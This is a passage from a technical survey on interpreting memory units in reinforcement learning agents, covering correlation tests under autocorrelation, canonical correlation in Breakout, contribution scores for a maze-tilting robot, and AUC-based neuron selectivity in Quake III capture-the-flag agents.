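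Yes-or-no variables also help to find a unit that peaks when the ball is in the middle of the screen, which a correlation with the ball's position can miss. If the researcher divides the screen into eight vertical strips and makes a yes-or-no variable for whether the ball is in each one, the unit will correlate with the middle strips. This requires eight variables instead of one.

### How high a correlation can arise by chance

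A standard significance test for a correlation assumes that the frames are independent. Under that assumption, if there is no real relation, the correlation r over N frames has a standard deviation of about 1/√N, and its absolute value exceeds 1.96/√N in 5% of cases. For 1,000 frames, that threshold is 0.06.

Consecutive frames of a game depend heavily on each other, because the ball moves only a short distance between them and the network computes each hidden state partly from the last. Autocorrelation measures this dependence as the correlation between a series and the same series one frame later. At an autocorrelation of 0.95, a series takes about 14 frames for its correlation with its starting point to fall by half. Two unrelated series that both change this slowly will often drift in the same direction, or in opposite directions, for long stretches, and either pattern produces a sizeable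 r.

Let a be the unit's autocorrelation and b the game variable's, and suppose that the resemblance shrinks by the same factor with every additional frame. For two unrelated series, the variance of r is then approximately

(1/N) · (1 + 2ab + 2(ab)² + 2(ab)³ + …) = (1/N) · (1 + ab)/(1 − ab)

For independent frames the variance would be 1/N. The record is therefore worth only as much as a smaller number of independent frames, the effective sample size:

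N_eff = N(1 − ab)/(1 + ab)

With a = b = 0.95, the product ab is 0.9025, and 1,000 frames are worth 1,000 × 0.0975/1.9025, or about 51. The 5% threshold rises from 0.06 to 1.96/√51, about 0.27. The thresholds for other levels of autocorrelation, again with 1,000 frames, are as follows:

| Autocorrelation of both series | Effective sample | 5% threshold for the absolute value of r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.06 |
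| 0.5 | 600 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 105 | 0.19 |
| 0.95 | 51 | 0.27 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.62 |

If both series have an autocorrelation of 0.95, about 66% of unrelated pairs would exceed the uncorrected threshold of 0.06, instead of the intended 5%. An effective sample of 1,000 would then require about 19,500 frames.

Autocorrelation also distorts the ranking. Against a variable with an autocorrelation of 0.95, a fast unit with an autocorrelation of 0.5 has an effective sample size of 356, while a slow unit at 0.99 has only 31. Chance correlations will therefore typically be more than three times as large for the slow unit, so sorting by raw r favours slow units even when none of them track the variable. This is a problem when studying memory, because researchers are often looking for units that hold a value for a long time.

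Even with the corrected threshold, testing so many pairs produces false matches. If no unit has anything to do with the game, 5% of the 5,120 pairs will still pass, or 256 on average. Units that duplicate each other don't change this average, but they make the false matches occur in groups, so twenty units that seem to track the same variable may all reflect a single coincidence.

The top of the ranking is especially vulnerable to chance correlations, because sorting picks out the most extreme values. If the unit and variable in each of the 5,120 pairs were unrelated, and the pairs were independent of each other, the highest absolute correlation with an effective sample of 51 would usually be around 0.5, which could look convincing in a picture. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the 5% significance level by the number of tests, which raises the threshold to about 0.6.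 The correction is stricter than necessary when units or variables overlap. It also relies on the formula for the effective sample, which assumes that a signal's resemblance to its earlier values fades smoothly, and this isn't true of a ball bouncing back and forth between two walls.

### Comparing with time-shifted copies

A more direct remedy is to measure how high the correlations get when the timing is wrong. The researcher shifts the record of all the units by several hundred frames relative to the game variables and wraps the end around to the beginning. This breaks the alignment between the units and the game, but each series keeps its own values and, apart from the join, its slow drift. Correlations in the shifted record therefore show how high the correlations between these particular series can get by chance.

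To allow for the number of tests as well, the researcher shifts all the units by the same amount, records the highest absolute correlation in the entire table, and repeats this for many shifts. If a unit's absolute correlation in the real record exceeds 95% of these maximums, it is unlikely to be just the largest of 5,120 chance correlations. Shifting the units together keeps duplicate units aligned, so the threshold is no stricter than necessary. If slow and fast units differ a lot, the researcher can first divide each correlation by its usual size under shifting, so that slow units don't set the threshold for all the others.

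The shifts have to be long enough to break the alignment. At an autocorrelation of 0.95, a series still has a correlation of 0.08 with itself after 50 frames and less than 0.01 after 100. In a record of 1,000 frames, that leaves shifts from about 100 to 900. These aren't all separate tests, because shifts of 300 and 301 frames give almost the same result. If shifts need to be about 50 frames apart to count as different, only 17 fit. Even if the real correlation exceeded all 17, that would happen by chance about once in 18 times, so the record would be too short for a 5% test.

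This method can fail when both series have a trend. The number of destroyed bricks in Breakout only goes up until the wall is cleared, so a unit whose activation rises steadily through each episode will correlate with it even if the unit only tracks elapsed time. If both rise in a straight line, their correlation is 1. Shifting one of them by half an episode changes the correlation to −0.5, because the wrapped series now drops suddenly in the middle. Any shift between a tenth and nine tenths of the episode gives a correlation of at most 0.5 in absolute value, so the time-tracking unit would easily pass the test.

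Swapping episodes provides a better comparison. The researcher correlates the units from one episode with the destroyed bricks from another, aligning both at the start. The steady rise is present in both episodes, so the swapped correlation is also close to 1, and the rise alone is not evidence that a unit counts bricks. A unit that does count them should correlate more strongly with its own episode, because it rises at the moments when that episode's bricks disappear.

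### When the paddle follows the ball

A correlation can pass all of these tests and still be misleading about what a unit tracks. A skilled Breakout player keeps the paddle under the ball, so their horizontal positions are nearly equal for most of the game, and any unit that tracks one will correlate with the other. The agent's own policy creates this correlation, as it did for the agent that always turned left after picking up the key.

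Suppose the horizontal positions of the paddle and the ball have a correlation of 0.95, and a unit has a correlation of 0.9 with the ball's position and is related to the paddle's only through the ball. Its correlation with the paddle's position will be 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The unit might well rank first for paddle position, and a researcher who hadn't included the ball among the variables would call it a paddle unit.

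Partial correlation can sometimes separate the two. It measures how far a unit h and a variable y vary together after one removes the part of each that a straight line can predict from another variable z:

r_{hy·z} = (r_hy − r_hz r_yz) / √((1 − r_hz²)(1 − r_yz²))

The unit's partial correlation with the paddle, controlling for the ball, is zero because the numerator is 0.855 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 0. Its partial correlation with the ball, controlling for the paddle, is about 0.54. The unit therefore tracks the ball. However, only about 10% of the variance in the ball's position is independent of the paddle's, so this conclusion depends on the few moments when the paddle lags behind or the agent misses. If the paddle's position always matched the ball's, the formula would divide by zero.

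Metz and colleagues point out that a researcher fully controls only the starting state of an episode, so one can't simply request frames in which the paddle and the ball are far apart. One way to weaken the correlation between their positions is to make the agent play less consistently. Anand and colleagues collected some of their data from a trained agent that took a random action 20% of the time and some from an agent that acted entirely at random. They did this to get varied data for their probes, but random actions also move the paddle away from the ball. Entirely random play weakens the correlation more, although it rarely reaches the later parts of a game. One can also feed the trained network frames from a random player and record its units, but its memory may behave differently in games it would never have played that way.

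Altering the screen, as in DRLIVE, separates the two variables more cleanly. If the researcher moves only the ball, a unit that tracks the ball should change, while one that tracks only the paddle should not. Researchers can use correlation to choose a short list of units for this experiment.

### Correlating combinations of units in Breakout

All of these calculations treat units one at a time, so they would miss a variable that several units represent together. In *Influence-aware Memory Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Suau, He and colleagues (2019) looked for combinations of units that correlate with the game, using canonical correlation analysis, a statistical method for comparing two sets of variables.

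In an ordinary recurrent agent, everything the network uses to choose the current action also goes into computing the next hidden state. Suau and colleagues argue that this fills the memory with details the agent doesn't need to remember. They added a feedforward branch, which processes the current screen without memory, alongside the recurrent one, and the network chooses its action from the outputs of both. An attention mechanism, which assigns changing weights to different regions of the picture, selects what reaches the recurrent branch. In Breakout, the attention mechanism has to follow the ball because the pixels worth remembering are in a different place in each frame.

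In a version of Breakout with randomly blanked frames, like Hausknecht and Stone's version of Pong, the agent with this design scored 83 on average, compared with 21 for an LSTM agent. Suau and colleagues then asked what each branch had learned to represent.

Let the vector h contain the values of the recurrent units and the vector v the two coordinates of the ball's velocity. Canonical correlation analysis finds a set of weights α for the units and a set β for the velocity coordinates that make the correlation between the two weighted sums as high as possible:

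ρ = max over α and β of correlation(α₁h₁ + … + α_n h_n, β₁v₁ + β₂v₂)

It then looks for another pair of weighted sums with the highest possible correlation, provided they don't correlate with the sums already found. The number of pairs can't exceed the size of the smaller set, which here is two. With only one game variable, the method amounts to ordinary linear regression of that variable on all the units.

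Canonical correlation analysis can give a different result from a ranking of single units. Suppose unit 1 holds the ball's velocity plus some unrelated signal, and unit 2 holds only the unrelated signal. If that signal has nine times the variance of the velocity, unit 1 has a correlation of 0.32 with the velocity, and unit 2 has none. Subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 recovers the velocity exactly. Canonical correlation analysis would find this combination, even though a ranking by single correlations would put unit 2 last.

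In Breakout, the two canonical correlations between the recurrent units and the ball's velocity were 0.98 and 0.90. When Suau and colleagues plotted the memory at each time step using the two corresponding combinations of units as axes, the points formed four distinct clusters, one for each of the ball's four possible directions. They also found a correlation of 0.96 between the feedforward branch and the number of bricks destroyed. They conclude that the feedforward branch handles information that doesn't need memorising, while the recurrent branch concentrates on hidden variables such as velocity.

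Correlations this high need a stricter test than those of single units, because the method fits the weights. A fitted combination of 128 units unrelated to a variable will still have a correlation of about 0.36 with it in 1,000 independent frames, and autocorrelation can push this much higher. The usual safeguard is to fit the weights on some episodes and measure the correlation on others, which Suau and colleagues don't mention doing. The velocity result is still plausible, since the feedforward branch receives only one frame and the agent would have to get the ball's direction from its memory. The paddle could explain part of the result, because it moves sideways with the ball, but it can't move up and down, and the clusters also separate upward from downward motion.

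The evidence for a division of labour between the branches is weaker. The feedforward branch could not have represented velocity from a single frame, so its part in the division follows from the design. To show that the recurrent branch leaves out what it doesn't need to remember, one would also need a low correlation between its units and the number of bricks destroyed. Suau and colleagues don't report this correlation. The analysis also doesn't rank the recurrent units. One could sort them by their weights in α, but when two units are near-duplicates, the method can divide the weight between them in many ways with almost no effect on the correlation.

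## A maze robot: ranking units by contribution to the chosen action

A unit can correlate strongly with the game without influencing the agent's next action. In *Analysis of the contribution and temporal dependency of LSTM layers*, Lee, van Baar and colleagues (2019) ranked the units in a robot's LSTM by their influence, measured as how much each unit adds to the score of the action the robot takes.

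### The robot and its training

The task is a marble game described in *Sim-to-Real Transfer Learning using Robustified Controllers in Robotic Tasks involving Complex Dynamics* (van Baar, Sullivan and colleagues, 2018). A robot arm tilts a circular maze of concentric rings to roll a ball from the outermost ring through a series of gates into the centre. The agent has five actions. Four tilt the maze by 1° in either direction around the x-axis or the y-axis, up to a maximum of 5°, and the fifth leaves it as it is. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each gate the ball passes towards the centre and −1 for each gate it passes in the wrong direction.

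An overhead camera supplies an 84-by-84-pixel image about 4.3 times a second. Convolutional layers and one further layer turn each image into 256 features, and a 256-unit LSTM receives these along with the previous action and reward. As in Pong, a single image doesn't show the ball's motion, so the agent needs memory to brake in time.

Training directly on the robot took about 3.5 million steps, or more than nine days of continuous play at that frame rate. Van Baar's group therefore trained the agent in a simulator first. They varied friction, damping, the ball's mass and the camera delay between episodes so that the agent wouldn't depend on one exact setting. After 4 million simulated steps, the agent needed only about 55,000 steps on the robot, less than four hours of play, to solve the maze reliably.

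Lee and colleagues noticed that the LSTM was harder to transfer to the real robot than the layers before it. They wanted to know which units mattered and how far back the network's memory reached, because this might show which timing differences between the simulator and the robot were making the transfer difficult.

### From activation to contribution

Ranking units by the size of their activations, as in the Doom study, ignores the readout weights. Units could also be ranked by gradient. In this network a single linear layer turns the hidden state into action scores, so the gradient is just the readout weight. The weight measures how sensitive the score is to the unit, but a unit with a large weight adds almost nothing to the score while its activation is near zero. The weights are also fixed after training, so a ranking by gradient would be the same every time the agent chose a given action.

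Lee and colleagues multiplied the two. Let a be the chosen action, w_{a,j} the readout weight from unit j to that action, and h_{t,j} the unit's activation. They set negative products to zero, because the chosen action is the one with the highest score and positive products are what raise it, and divided by the total:

contribution_j = max(0, w_{a,j} h_{t,j}) / Σ_k max(0, w_{a,k} h_{t,k})

An invented network with three units shows the calculation:

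| Unit | Activation | Readout weight | Product | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 18% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 82% |
| 3 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

Unit 1 would rank first by activation alone, while unit 2 would rank first and unit 3 second by readout weight alone, even though unit 3 is lowering the action's score. If unit 2's activation fell to 0.01, its contribution would drop to 18%, but it would still rank first by weight.

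The percentages are shares of the sum of the positive products, 0.49, not of the action's score, which is 0.09 + 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.01. The robot can choose an action with a negative score if the other actions score lower.

### Units for one action or one ring

Lee and colleagues applied the formula to a run of about 140 steps on the real robot. At each step they kept the smallest group of top units that together supplied more than half the total contribution. This group always contained fewer than 10% of the units, or at most 25 of the 256.

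This figure may not be evidence of specialisation, because a network without any could produce a similar one. Suppose the readout weights followed a bell curve around zero and the activations were spread evenly between −1 and 1, independently of the weights. About half of the products would be negative and drop out, and the largest of the rest, from roughly 9% of the units, would supply half of the total. Showing that training had concentrated the contributions would take a figure well below 9%, or a comparison with shuffled weights.

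Some units passed the threshold for only one action. Lee and colleagues also compared the contributions with the ball's position and picked out four units. Units 129 and 147 contributed only when the ball was in a small region of the maze, and units 239 and 116 only when it was in a particular ring.

The formula could create some of these patterns, because it uses a different set of readout weights whenever the chosen action changes. For example, suppose a unit stays at 0.5 throughout the run and has a weight of 2 for one tilt and negative weights for all other actions. Its contribution is positive only when the agent chooses that tilt, so it looks like a unit for that action. If the agent chooses that tilt only near one gate, the unit also looks like a detector of that gate, even though its activation never changes.

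Constant activation is a less likely explanation for units 239 and 116 if the agent used several actions in each ring. But a unit that only tracks elapsed time could also appear to respond to the ball's position, as with the destroyed bricks in Breakout, because the ball entered the second ring at step 10, the third at step 53 and the innermost area at step 142. Plotting the four units' activations against the ball's position in many runs would help separate these possibilities. Even a unit that does respond to position needn't be using memory, since the current image shows the ball.

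### Gate timing and a run without memory

To find out how far ahead the network prepares a contribution, Lee and colleagues found each interval in which a unit's LSTM gate stayed above a threshold, then the first step in that interval at which the unit's contribution exceeded a second threshold. They call the delay between the start of the interval and that step the preceding offset. For example, if a unit's output gate opens at step 60 and the unit starts contributing at step 72, the offset is 12.

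They measured these offsets for all units in 40 simulated tests with different starting positions for the ball. When the ball was far from the centre, the offsets were 10 steps or fewer. When it was 9 pixels from the centre, some exceeded 20 steps, or nearly five seconds. They attribute the longer offsets to the ball accelerating faster near the centre, so that the agent needs more time to slow it down before a turn.

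There are simpler explanations. An offset can't be longer than the time since the test began, and a ball that starts in an outer ring reaches the inner ones later. In the run on the real robot, the ball left the first ring after 10 steps, so an offset of 20 was impossible there. An open output gate doesn't mean the unit is holding old information, because new input can change its cell state during the delay. The unit might hold the same value throughout and start contributing only because the agent switched to a different action.

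Lee and colleagues tested the role of memory more directly by running the network without its previous hidden state and cell state. The agent could still move the ball towards the inner rings, but it took longer to get the ball through the gate one ring from the centre than through those in the outer rings. This suggests that memory helps most near the centre, although they report no times or number of runs. It also shows that the LSTM units can guide the ball through much of the maze using only current input, which includes the previous action and reward. Because the experiment removed the whole memory at once, it doesn't show whether the highly ranked units mattered more than the others. Lee and colleagues describe their analysis as preliminary and say they planned to evaluate it with controlled experiments.

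### DynamicsExplorer: sorting and searching combinations of units

The same research group later built *DynamicsExplorer* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2020), a visual tool for diagnosing the maze agent. They considered a heat map of 256 raw units too large to work with, so they applied principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of units that varies most across all recorded steps, then the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The tool shows the components that together explain more than 90% of the variance, with the most variable at the top, so it sorts combinations of units rather than individual ones.

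The tool also calculates how much each component adds to an action's score. Let p_{t,j} be the value of component j after subtracting the average hidden state, and let m_{i,j} be the weight of unit i in that component. Its contribution to action a is

p_{t,j} · (m_{1,j} w_{a,1} + … + m_{n,j} w_{a,n})

Unlike the earlier score, this one is zero for a unit that never changes, because it subtracts the unit's average. The user can also follow a unit's contribution to one action through a whole episode, including steps when the agent chose something else, so a change of action no longer looks like a change in the memory.

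Sorting by variance can still rank important components low. A component with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a combined readout weight of 5 typically moves the action's score by 0.5. A component with a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 0.1 typically moves it by 0.1, but ranks far higher.

To test an idea about a pattern, the user selects a segment of one episode and some components, and the tool searches all other episodes for similar segments. It uses a form of dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses one sequence to match another, so a match can start at any step and be longer or shorter than the original. The user can also search for similar paths of the ball and then compare the hidden states.

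He and colleagues recorded 120 simulated episodes, combining 12 starting positions with 10 levels of friction. They began with a four-step stretch in which the agent repeated one tilt near a gate. Searching by a single component returned stretches with the same actions but with the ball elsewhere in the maze. They compared one of these with the original and selected the two components that differed most. Searching by both components returned eight stretches that matched the original in actions and ball position. The two components also made large contributions to the repeated tilt.

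He and colleagues conclude that the pair is highly correlated with the ball's location and the maze's tilt near that gate. Some correlation was to be expected, because they chose these components for distinguishing this place from another. They don't report how often the ball passed the gate without producing the pattern. They also couldn't extend the result to the rest of the maze, which they name as the tool's main limitation. The other limitations they list are that an expert has to find the patterns and that the tool leaves out the cell state.

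They also investigated episodes in which the ball rolled past the gate it should have entered. This happened mostly at low friction and from starting positions at the top right. Another 300 training steps with the ball starting there fixed the problem, compared with about 10,000 when the starting positions were random. The map of the ball's paths, not the hidden states, made this reduction possible. They then searched for the components that differed before and after this extra training. The six closest matches all came from the original agent, and in all six the ball overshot at the same gate. They took this as confirmation that the pattern contributed to the error, but the pattern could equally be a consequence of the ball arriving too fast. Changing the components directly would help settle this, but they left that for future work.

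### What the contribution score gets wrong

The score of Lee and colleagues can miss a unit that stores information for later. Suppose unit A switches on when the ball passes a gate and has a readout weight of zero for all five actions. Unit B has large readout weights but switches on only if A is on and the ball is approaching the next gate. A's contribution is zero at every step, although B would never switch on without it. An LSTM unit with large readout weights can also score zero while its output gate is closed, whatever its cell state holds.

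*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes this division of labour in a real Sokoban agent. The layer that chooses the agent's action gets the next move from a few channels, while other channels hold the longer plan. *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* describes something similar in motor cortex, where patterns of activity build up or persist before a movement without driving it.

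The opposite error is to rank a unit highly when it has no effect on the choice. If a unit with an activation of 0.9 has a readout weight of 2 for every action, it adds 1.8 to all five action scores, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. But if the other positive products for the chosen action add up to 1.2, the unit's contribution is 60%.

One remedy is to compare the chosen action a with the runner-up b and score each unit by the difference it makes between them:

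margin_j = (w_{a,j} − w_{b,j}) h_{t,j}

If the three units in the earlier example have readout weights of 0.1, 2 and 3 for the runner-up, the ranking reverses:

| Unit | Contribution | Product for chosen action | Product for runner-up | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 2 | 82% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.0 |

The chosen action scores −0.01 and the runner-up scores −1.01. The chosen action wins entirely because of unit 3, which lowers both scores but lowers the runner-up's more. The original formula gives unit 3 zero credit and divides all the credit between two units that don't affect the choice.

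In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) identified the same problem in methods that highlight which parts of an agent's input explain its action. Removing the white queen from a chess position may lower the expected reward of every move, so a method based only on the chosen move's expected reward marks the queen as important even if it has nothing to do with that move. Their alternative applies a softmax to the expected rewards and measures how much the chosen move's share falls when a piece is removed, which cancels any change common to all moves. It also lowers the score of a piece whose removal mainly changes the balance among the other moves. On 100 chess puzzles, it matched three experts' choices of important pieces more closely than two earlier methods did. The study did not score recurrent units, but the same calculation would work for them.

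Language model researchers use a score similar to Lee's, called direct logit attribution, to measure how much each component adds to the score of a possible next word. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) examines how it can mislead when a later component removes what an earlier one added, so that their effects largely cancel. The same can happen with two units of the maze agent. If one adds 1 to the chosen action's score and the other subtracts 1, setting negative products to zero leaves the first with a large contribution even though the pair adds nothing.

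The top units may also not be enough to reproduce the agent's choice. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) ranked the components of a transformer, a network without recurrent memory, by how much the output changed when each one was replaced. It then restored the components in that order to a fully altered network. Restoring the first 50 brought no improvement, and the network needed almost all the components to behave normally. This ranking measures the effect of replacement rather than weight times activation, so the result doesn't apply directly to the maze agent. A simple version of the test for that agent needs only the recorded hidden states and the readout weights. It would recalculate all five action scores at each step from the top units alone and count how often the same action still scored highest.

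### Testing each unit with artificial signals

Slow units could be good candidates for the stored information that a contribution score misses. The method of Hasani and colleagues, which feeds artificial signals to isolated LSTM units, includes a direct measure of speed among its five metrics:

| Metric | Input | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Output change | Step from 0 to 1 | Final response minus initial response |
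| Settling time | Step from 0 to 1 | Time from the step until the output is within a set range of its final value |
| Amplitude | Sine wave | Size of the swing in the output |
| Frequency | Sine wave | Frequency with the most energy in the output |
| Correlation | Sine wave | Σ (x_t − x̄)(y_t − ȳ), for input x and output y |

They expected two of the metrics, output change and amplitude, to identify important units. Unlike a Pearson correlation, the last metric doesn't divide by the spread of either signal, so a unit with a larger output can score higher than another even if it follows the input no more closely.

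They first tried the method on a 64-unit network that reads handwritten digits one pixel at a time and classifies them. In isolation, about 20 units settled quickly and 10 slowly. When the complete network processed an image of a 6, the fast units reacted almost immediately and the slow ones somewhat later, so in this case the isolated responses were a fair guide to the units' timing in normal use.

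For the ablation check, they trained networks of 128 units on four tasks: classifying the digits, forecasting the S&P 500 share index, forecasting carbon dioxide levels at Mauna Loa, and classifying the structure of proteins. They switched off one unit at a time and measured the increase in error. In the digit and carbon dioxide networks, the error tended to increase more when the unit had a large amplitude or a large output change in either direction. In the share-price network, this pattern was clearest at the extremes of the ranking. In the protein network, the average increase in error was about the same regardless of a unit's rank.

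Hasani and colleagues count the protein result as a success because their metrics had rated those units as roughly equal, but their summary figures make this hard to accept. The output changes in the protein network had a spread of 0.54, almost the same as the 0.58 in the digit network, where the ranking did predict damage. The ranking also predicted damage in the carbon dioxide network, where the spread was only 0.12. They smoothed the damage over neighbouring units in the ranking to show the trends, and they don't report how well a unit's score predicts the damage from removing that unit.

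None of the four networks was a reinforcement learning agent. Their outputs didn't affect their next inputs, whereas each tilt of the maze changes the robot's next image. The digit network received a single number at each step, while the maze robot's LSTM receives 262 (256 image features, five for the previous action and one for the reward). A researcher would have to decide which inputs carry the artificial signal, and a unit that responds strongly to one may not respond to the others.

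## Capture-the-flag and blind navigation agents: units scored as event detectors

An agent has to keep track of many yes-or-no facts, such as whether an opponent has taken its flag or whether it hit a wall on its last step. A unit that tracks one of these facts should have one range of values when the fact is true and another when it's false. A researcher can score the unit as a detector by comparing how often its value falls in the first range when the fact is true with how often it does when the fact is false.

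### Hits and false alarms

To treat a unit as a detector, the researcher picks a threshold and counts an alarm on every frame where the unit's value exceeds it. The hit rate is the share of event frames with an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all other frames with an alarm. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate.

Suppose an event occupies 20 of 1,000 frames, and a unit takes only three values:

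| Unit's value | Event frames | Other frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 49 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 882 |

The threshold can then fall in four places:

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| 0.7 | 60% | 5% | 94.3% |
| 0.3 | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 2% |

Accuracy, the share of frames that the detector classifies correctly, is highest when the detector never fires. A unit stuck at zero would also reach 98% accuracy, so ranking units by accuracy can't separate useful units from dead ones when the event is rare.

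The area under the curve, or AUC, avoids this problem. The researcher plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold, joins the points and measures the area below the line. For the invented unit it is 0.91. The AUC is the probability that the unit's value is higher on a randomly chosen event frame than on a randomly chosen other frame, if ties count as half. A perfect detector scores 1 and a dead unit scores 0.5. A unit that reliably switches off during the event scores 0 but still tracks the event, so a ranking should use the larger of the AUC and 1 minus the AUC.

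Unlike a Pearson correlation, the AUC doesn't depend on how common the event is. That makes it suitable for comparing detectors of rare and common events, but it can also make a detector of rare events look better than it is. At the threshold of 0.3, the invented unit produces 98 false alarms and 18 hits, so its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is only 16%. Anyone using the unit as an alarm should check its precision as well as the AUC.

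The AUC is also reliable only when the event pushes the unit's value in one direction. A unit that stays near zero during the event and swings equally far to either side otherwise would score about 0.5. A unit that tracks a combination of conditions can also score low when tested against just one of them, though the effect is milder. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) matches the neurons of trained agents to yes-or-no conditions joined by "and" or "or". In an agent that lands a spacecraft, one neuron is active when the craft is either high up or moving fast sideways. If the craft were high for 20% of frames and fast but not high for another 40%, a perfect detector of this combination would have an AUC of only 0.75 for height.

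Researchers haven't settled on one score for how well a neuron matches a concept. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) lists the scores used in earlier studies of vision and language models, which include recall (also called the hit rate), precision, F1, accuracy, AUC and several kinds of correlation.

### Two hundred questions about a game

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used both AUC and accuracy to study an agent that plays capture the flag in a version of the shooter Quake III Arena. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 such agents together over about 450,000 games, in teams of two on randomly generated maps. A player scores a capture by carrying the opponents' flag to its own base while its team's flag is there. A tagged carrier drops the flag, which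 is then "stray" until someone touches it. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

The agent receives an 84 by 84 pixel image 15 times a second, so a five-minute game lasts 4,500 steps. Its memory consists of two LSTMs. The fast one updates at every step, and the slow one takes in the fast one's hidden state at a longer interval, which started between 5 and 20 steps and was adjusted by training. The slow LSTM outputs a forecast, which is a probability distribution over a vector of numbers. The fast LSTM outputs its own distribution over the same vector after processing the newest image, and training penalises differences between the two distributions. The network draws one sample from the fast distribution and computes the action from it through further nonlinear layers. No single set of readout weights links a unit to an action, so the contribution score used on the maze robot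 wouldn't apply.

The agent also has an external memory that it can write to and read from. The analysis of what the agent knows covers only the two hidden states, so it can miss a fact stored in this memory until the agent reads it.

Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game and asked each at five time offsets, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which gives 200 features. Examples include whether the agent is carrying the flag, has just had its teammate in view, or is about to enter the opponents' base. If a frame is one step of the agent, the offsets cover only 1.3 seconds in either direction, so the questions about the past test fairly short-term memory.

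For each feature, they trained a linear probe on both hidden states, using 4.5 million game situations, the equivalent of 1,000 full games. They gave the "yes" and "no" cases equal weight in training and scored the probe's output by AUC. They also tested each probe on whole games it had not been trained on, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

The probe for "both flags are stray" had an AUC of 91%, compared with 70% in a baseline agent trained by playing against itself. Jaderberg and colleagues report that their agent was particularly good at encoding features of the past. The baseline had one LSTM instead of two, different training partners and a different reward, so we can't tell from the gap which of these was responsible. The invented unit above also had an AUC of 91%, and most of its alarms were false. If both flags are rarely stray at once, the agent's memory may separate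 the two cases well on average but still be a poor basis for concluding that both flags are stray at a given moment.

Probes repeated at different stages of training showed that the agent first learned about its own base, then about the opponents' base and picking up the flag. It learned about tagging and its teammate's situation later.

### Single neurons for the state of the flags

The search for single units used a different score. Jaderberg and colleagues recorded 450,000 steps from 100 games against scripted bots of medium skill. For each feature, they fitted a decision tree of depth 1, which classifies each step by whether one unit's value exceeds a threshold. The fitting procedure tries the units and thresholds and keeps the split that gives the lowest average impurity across the two groups, weighted by their size. A group's impurity is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of its steps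 in which the feature is present. If the tree classified more than 97% of the steps correctly, they called its unit distinctly selective.

This cutoff has the same weakness as plain accuracy. For the invented unit, the procedure would choose the threshold of 0.3. Only 18 of the 116 frames above it are event frames, so the most accurate rule answers "no" both above and below the threshold. That rule never detects the event, but it is right on 98% of frames and passes. Every unit would pass for any event that occupies less than 3% of the steps, unless the tree gave rare cases extra weight, which the supplement doesn't mention.

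How much this affects the published neurons depends on how common their states are. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) describes one neuron that activates when the agent's flag is taken and another that activates when a teammate holds a flag. The second state is probably common, because two of these agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than two humans did, so one of them must be carrying a flag much of the time. If a teammate held the flag on 20% of steps, a useless unit would reach only 80%, so 97% would be a large improvement, although the neuron could still miss up to 15% of those steps. The first state may be much rarer in these recordings, because the agents beat bots of this level in nearly every game. The paper also plots the distribution of the selected neurons' activations in each situation, which is better evidence than the 97% rule because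 a low base rate can't inflate it.

The agent had four highly selective neurons, and the self-play baseline had two. Jaderberg and colleagues compare the neuron selective for a teammate carrying the flag to concept cells, which are neurons in the human brain that respond to a particular person or thing however it appears.

None of this establishes that the neurons store information over time. The game displays the status of the flags on the screen, so a unit could track it from the display. Saliency maps suggest that the neuron encoding whether an opponent holds the flag relies on the display at least some of the time. In the example shown, this neuron was most sensitive first to the opponent carrying the flag, then to both opponents, and then, after the carrier had been tagged and the flag returned, to the information on the screen.

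Jaderberg and colleagues stress that nobody trained the agents to model these facts. The agents weren't trained on the probes' questions, but some of those questions concerned events that affected their reward. The reward came from 13 game events, including "teammate picked up the flag" and "opponents picked up the flag". The network was also trained to predict reward, and its fast LSTM received the previous step's reward as an input. It isn't surprising, then, that flag possession, of all 40 topics, has units to itself.

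After 45,000 games, information about whether a teammate had the flag was spread over many of the agent's units, and by around 200,000 games a single neuron represented it. Training may have gradually concentrated the information in that neuron. The neuron could also have arisen in one agent and spread through the population by copying, because whenever an agent's estimated chance of beating a sampled rival was below 70%, the training procedure replaced its entire network with a copy of the rival's. The 97% rule also makes the change look more abrupt than it may have been, since a unit that improves from 96% to 98% goes from uncounted to counted.

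Other units may carry the same fact as a selective neuron, but the decision tree identifies only the best unit, however close the others come. For each question, Jaderberg and colleagues also mapped every unit's average value when the answer is yes minus its average when the answer is no, which shows selectivity across the whole memory. The study's ablations removed parts of the design, such as the slow LSTM, rather than single neurons, so they don't show whether the agent relies on these four neurons.

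Similar neurons exist in an agent trained for a different purpose. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) studied agents that learn by following an expert through a simulated world. In a linear probe for the expert's presence, the units with the largest weights had activations of opposite sign depending on whether the expert was there. Looking at which activations varied over an episode revealed another unit, the "goal neuron", which fires when the agent enters a goal and stays active while the agent remains inside, whether or not the agent receives a reward. This helps distinguish reaching a goal from being rewarded, which usually occur together, just as the positions of the ball and paddle are usually related in Breakout.

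### Ten numbers for a collision

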